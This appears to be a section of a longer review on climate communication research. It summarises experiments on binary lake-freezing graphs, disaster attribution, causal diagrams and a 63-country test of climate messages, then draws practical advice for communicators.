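Unlike a crash, gradual warming doesn't happen on a particular date. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make it more noticeable. They recruited 799 Americans online and showed them data about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skate. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature in each year from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. To keep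 the comparison fair, the researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends.

Participants who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. The lake group also thought the town had warmed more (7.3 against 6.6), although they had not seen any temperatures.

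The result appeared again with 440 new participants, and with 301 people in a version with a trend line through the temperatures. It also appeared with records from five real lakes, where the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7. In another experiment, people who saw either graph gave higher ratings than people who saw no graph, and the lake graph raised ratings more.

Liu and colleagues suspected that viewers saw a sudden change in the record of lake freezing, even though the researchers had made the chance of freezing fall at a steady rate. In a survey of 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake graph reported a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw the temperature graph.

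A computer model that searched for the most likely moment of change had a similar tendency. For each year, it calculated how well the record fitted one fixed chance of the lake freezing before that year and another afterwards. For temperatures, it did the same with two averages. A few slightly warmer winters can look like ordinary variation around an average, but if a lake freezes in nine winters out of ten and later in only two out of ten, it looks as if something changed in between.

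The illusion of a sudden shift probably explains only a small part of the lake graph's advantage. People who saw a shift rated the effect of climate change higher, but the lake graph produced higher ratings than the other graph both among people who saw a shift (7.9 against 7.2) and among those who didn't (6.9 against 6.5). On these figures, about a fifth of the gap between the graphs comes from more people seeing a shift in the lake graph. The true share could be larger, since a yes-or-no answer does not measure how big the shift seemed.

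Part of the lake graph's effect may be emotional. When the researchers relabelled the graph "above 29°F" and "below 29°F" instead of saying whether the lake froze, its effect shrank if the trend was unclear but changed little if the trend was obvious.

A higher rating is not necessarily more accurate, because nobody knows the right score out of 10. Participants spent about two minutes on the task and gave their ratings immediately, and Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect would last or fade as people got used to such graphs. The lake graph also shows only that something changed and contains nothing about fuel. The question mentioned climate change, so participants did not have to work out the cause.

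### Telling people who caused the disaster

Scientists can now estimate how much human-caused warming contributed to a particular heatwave or flood. *Attribution to anthropogenic causes helps prevent adverse events* (Diekert, Goeschl and König-Kersting, 2025) tests whether learning the cause of a disaster changes what people do next. In the experiment, 3,031 online workers played two rounds of a game for money, with a different partner each time and no mention of the climate.

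In each round, a player could choose a safe option worth $1 or a greedy one worth $3. If both partners chose the greedy option, both got nothing. A computer also drew a ball from an urn, and if the ball was red, which happened 40% of the time, both players got nothing whatever they had chosen. A greedy player could therefore end up with nothing because the partner was also greedy, because the ball was red, or both.

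The researchers looked at 614 players who had chosen the greedy option in the first round and got nothing. Some learned the cause and some did not. This is how many switched to the safe option in the second round:

| What the player learned | Switched to the safe option |
|---|---|
| Both partners had been greedy | 45% |
| Both partners had been greedy and the ball was red | 34% |
| Nothing about the cause | 32% |
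| The ball was red | 24% |

Players who learned that people had caused the loss became more careful in the second round. Learning the cause gave them no financial reason to change, because everyone already knew the odds and the second round had a new partner and a new draw. The greedy option was worth $1.08 on average and the safe one $0.60. Their caution therefore suggests that they felt regret, guilt or responsibility. Diekert and colleagues calculate that the added caution would cut the chance of another loss caused by greed alone from 29.4% to 17.9%.

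The game is an optimistic model of climate change because the players had no reason to doubt what they were told, and because each player's choice was half of the human cause, whereas one driver's emissions are a tiny fraction of the world's. Players who learned that greed and bad luck had both contributed behaved almost exactly like players who learned nothing, which is discouraging because a real heatwave always has natural causes as well as human ones. The researchers also measured behavior only in the next round, a few minutes later.

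*Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) combined survey answers from 71,922 people in 68 countries with estimates of how many people in each country extreme weather had affected over recent decades. Participants rated how much climate change had increased the impact of six kinds of extreme weather in their country. The average was 3.8 out of 5, so most people connect the two. Ratings were highest for heatwaves (3.9) and lowest for wildfires (3.7).

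People who linked extreme weather to climate change more strongly were more likely to support climate policies. For five of the seven hazards analysed, living in a more exposed country made no detectable difference to support. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in those with more heavy rain, but both patterns disappeared when the researchers allowed for land area and national beliefs about climate change. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not tell which participants had lived through a disaster, or whether those people connect extreme weather with climate change more readily than others.

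*Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure* (Wyss, Guizar Rosales and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,451 American Democrats and Republicans to weather records for their counties. Participants chose repeatedly between a larger bonus for themselves and lower carbon emissions. The choices affected real emissions, because the researchers traded emission certificates to match them. Participants had to move a mouse over each figure to see it, which showed how long they looked at the money and at the carbon.

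Extreme weather had no detectable overall effect on what people looked at or chose, whether it occurred in the previous 30 days or over longer periods of up to a year. Democrats had about twice the odds of making the climate-friendly choice. People who attributed extreme weather to climate change looked at the carbon figures more and made more climate-friendly choices. The link with attention remained after the researchers controlled for party.

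Both studies suggest that a disaster changes little unless people connect it with climate change, as van der Linden had also proposed. But both are correlational, and Cologna and colleagues note that people who already support climate policy may be more inclined to blame climate change for the weather. Neither team gave people new information about a disaster's cause, so the money game is the only experiment on that point.

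### Diagrams of cause and effect

A diagram can show a whole causal chain, which should help people notice causes beyond the nearest one. *Less is more* (Kleinberg and Marsh, 2023) tested this with decisions about body weight. In one question, an overweight man called Daniel spends his weekends watching television and cooking with his siblings, and participants chose the best advice for him from four options. One option was to add vegetables to his recipes, which would change his diet, the nearest cause of his weight. Another was to fast-forward through commercials, which acts one step earlier in the chain because food advertising affects what people eat.

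| What participants saw | Participants | Chose vegetables | Chose skipping commercials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diagram | 84 | 96% | 1% |
| A complex diagram of many influences on weight | 91 | 85% | 12% |
| A simple diagram with only advertising, diet and weight | 88 | 55% | 44% |

Participants could reasonably choose either the nearest cause or an earlier one. Acting on the nearest cause is more likely to work if each link in a chain can fail, but an early cause can also produce the same effect in other ways. Kleinberg and Marsh repeated the experiment with a complex diagram that highlighted the relevant chain in orange. The share who chose the nearest cause was 93% with no diagram, 80% with a plain complex diagram and 64% with the highlighted one.

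Advertising came first in the simple diagram, so people may have taken it for the root of the problem. In the complex diagram, it was one of many early causes. Where a diagram begins therefore influences which cause people want to act on. If a diagram of heat deaths starts with a heatwave, people will probably think of air conditioning and cooling centres, whereas more of them may think of emissions if it starts with fuel.

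Simple diagrams also helped people answer questions that the researchers considered to have one correct answer. People answered 84% of these questions about weight correctly with a simple diagram, and 68% with either a complex diagram or none. Results were similar for 12 other topics, including saving money, COVID-19 and carbon footprints, where people were right 73% of the time with a simple diagram, 60% with a complex one and 59% with none. Kleinberg and Marsh also let some participants choose how much information to see, and those who sought out the most complex version did worse.

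Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, objected that the wrong answers in such studies were often silly, such as getting takeaway pizza to lose weight, so people could reject them without understanding a mechanism. Müller asked 47 people in Dresden to choose between treatments for cracks and infections in horses' hooves, which they knew nothing about. Some treatments, such as disinfecting the crack, dealt only with the symptom. Others corrected the overgrown part of the hoof that caused it, and one acted on an earlier cause elsewhere in the hoof.

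Each participant solved five problems, each with a different amount of information. With no information about causes, 53% thought treating the symptom was best and 4% chose the earliest cause. With a full diagram of the mechanism and everything around it, 47% still chose the symptom, but 23% chose the earliest cause. Five people chose a useless or harmful treatment when they had no information about causes, and nobody did with the full diagram. Treatments in the middle of the chain were about as popular with the diagram as without it.

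Participants had never learned to think in terms of symptoms and root causes, and some were surprised to hear afterwards that they had treated only a symptom. Others said they had picked the one-step treatment because it was the most direct. Some may have thought that an infection needs disinfecting whatever else happens, which is reasonable. Müller also found slight signs of something like the weakening effect. Ratings of the helpful treatments fell from 3.9 to 3.4, on a scale from −5 to 5, when the diagram showed the whole mechanism in context instead of a single link.

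Müller's percentages are rough because the study had only 47 participants, and neither study measured whether people remembered a diagram later. Together the studies suggest that a diagram can make acting on an early cause more attractive but does not stop people from preferring the quick fix. For the climate, the quick fix is often worth having, because air conditioning saves lives in this summer's heatwave, while lower emissions would act too slowly to help.

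### Eleven messages in 63 countries

Researchers often justify making a risk more visible on the grounds that worried people are more willing to act. *Know Your Stripes?* (2025), an assessment of the coloured stripes that scientists use to show warming, cites numerous studies that found strong correlations between worry and willingness to act. The largest experiment on climate messages shows why these correlations are not enough to support the argument.

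Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, asked experts to propose messages and tested 11 of them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The study ran from July 2022 to July 2023, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data. A comparison group read a passage from a literary text. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share a fact about meat, dairy and emissions on social media.

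Finally, they could do a tedious task for up to eight pages, picking out numbers that fitted a rule. For every page that a participant completed, the researchers paid for a real tree. The best message was different for each result:

| Result | Best message | Gain over the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | Making climate change feel closer | 2.3 points |
| Support for climate policies (0 to 100) | Writing a letter to someone in a future generation | 2.6 points |
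| Willingness to share information | Arousing negative emotions | 12.1% |
| Pages of the tree-planting task | None | None |

Four messages reduced tree planting, including the three that had worked best for belief, policy support and sharing. This may be partly because these four messages took the longest, and people who had just written a letter may have had less patience for a page of numbers. When the researchers allowed for the length of each message, five others appeared to increase tree planting, including the message about the scientific consensus. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs further testing.

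Belief rose only slightly, partly because it already averaged about 86 out of 100. But the messages also had little effect on sceptics, whose beliefs had the most room to rise. None of the 11 messages taught the greenhouse mechanism, so the study did not test whether Ranney and Clark's approach would have done better. The researchers measured everything in one session, and even the best message might have had no effect a week later.

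*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) reports a similar contest that included feedback on people's own carbon footprints. Such feedback links a driver's own actions to the climate, but it did not motivate people to change their behaviour. BP first developed and promoted carbon footprint tools, and the US Environmental Protection Agency and the environmental group WWF also promote them.

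### What a communicator can use

The best-supported advice, based on tens of thousands of people in many countries, is not to expect a short message to change behaviour. The message that aroused negative emotions increased sharing the most but reduced tree planting, so a campaign that aims to change behaviour should measure what people do, not just how often they share its posts.

Explaining how a hazard works helps when people do not know or do not believe in the mechanism. The evidence that it improves understanding is fairly strong and the evidence that it increases belief is moderate, because the experiments included later tests but came mainly from one pair of researchers. To guard against the weakening effect, a communicator can state the overall relationship along with the steps, for example by saying that scientists measure how much the planet warms for each tonne of carbon dioxide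 and can explain why. No experiment has tested that combination.

There is strong evidence that a yes-or-no record, such as whether a lake froze each winter, makes slow change look more serious, but the evidence covers only the first impressions of Americans online. Liu and colleagues recommend showing both a yes-or-no graph and a temperature graph. A local newspaper, for example, could print how many times a nearby lake froze in each decade next to the winter temperatures. The yes-or-no record on its own leads many people to see a sudden shift, and it hides how far the temperature has moved, because a winter in which the lake almost froze looks the same as one that was far too warm for ice.

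The evidence supports diagrams that show only the path that matters for the decision, starting with the cause people can act on. Several experiments by the same researchers gave consistent results, but participants made hypothetical choices with the diagram in view.

The case for telling people what caused a disaster is weaker because it relies on an abstract game and on correlations. Such messages also need to include the size of the human contribution. Diekert and colleagues give the example of a July 2023 heatwave in China, which warming had turned from a 1-in-250-year event into a 1-in-5-year event. At today's rate, about 50 such heatwaves would occur in 250 years, and only one of them would have occurred without warming, so it is close to the truth to say that climate change caused the 2023 heatwave.

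If warming makes a type of storm 20% more likely, six such storms happen where five would have happened without it. A reporter who says that climate change caused a particular one will be wrong five times out of six, even if warming made all six a little worse. The IPCC is also much more certain about warming's effect on heat extremes than on drought or tropical cyclones. A campaign that links every disaster to climate change as confidently as it links heatwaves will therefore sometimes overstate the link, and its audience may hear the correction from someone who wants to discredit the campaign's other claims.

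None of these researchers measured what happens when people discover an exaggeration. But Ranney and Clark's participants lost confidence after reading a few misleading statistics, and the players in the money game responded to causes they had no reason to doubt.
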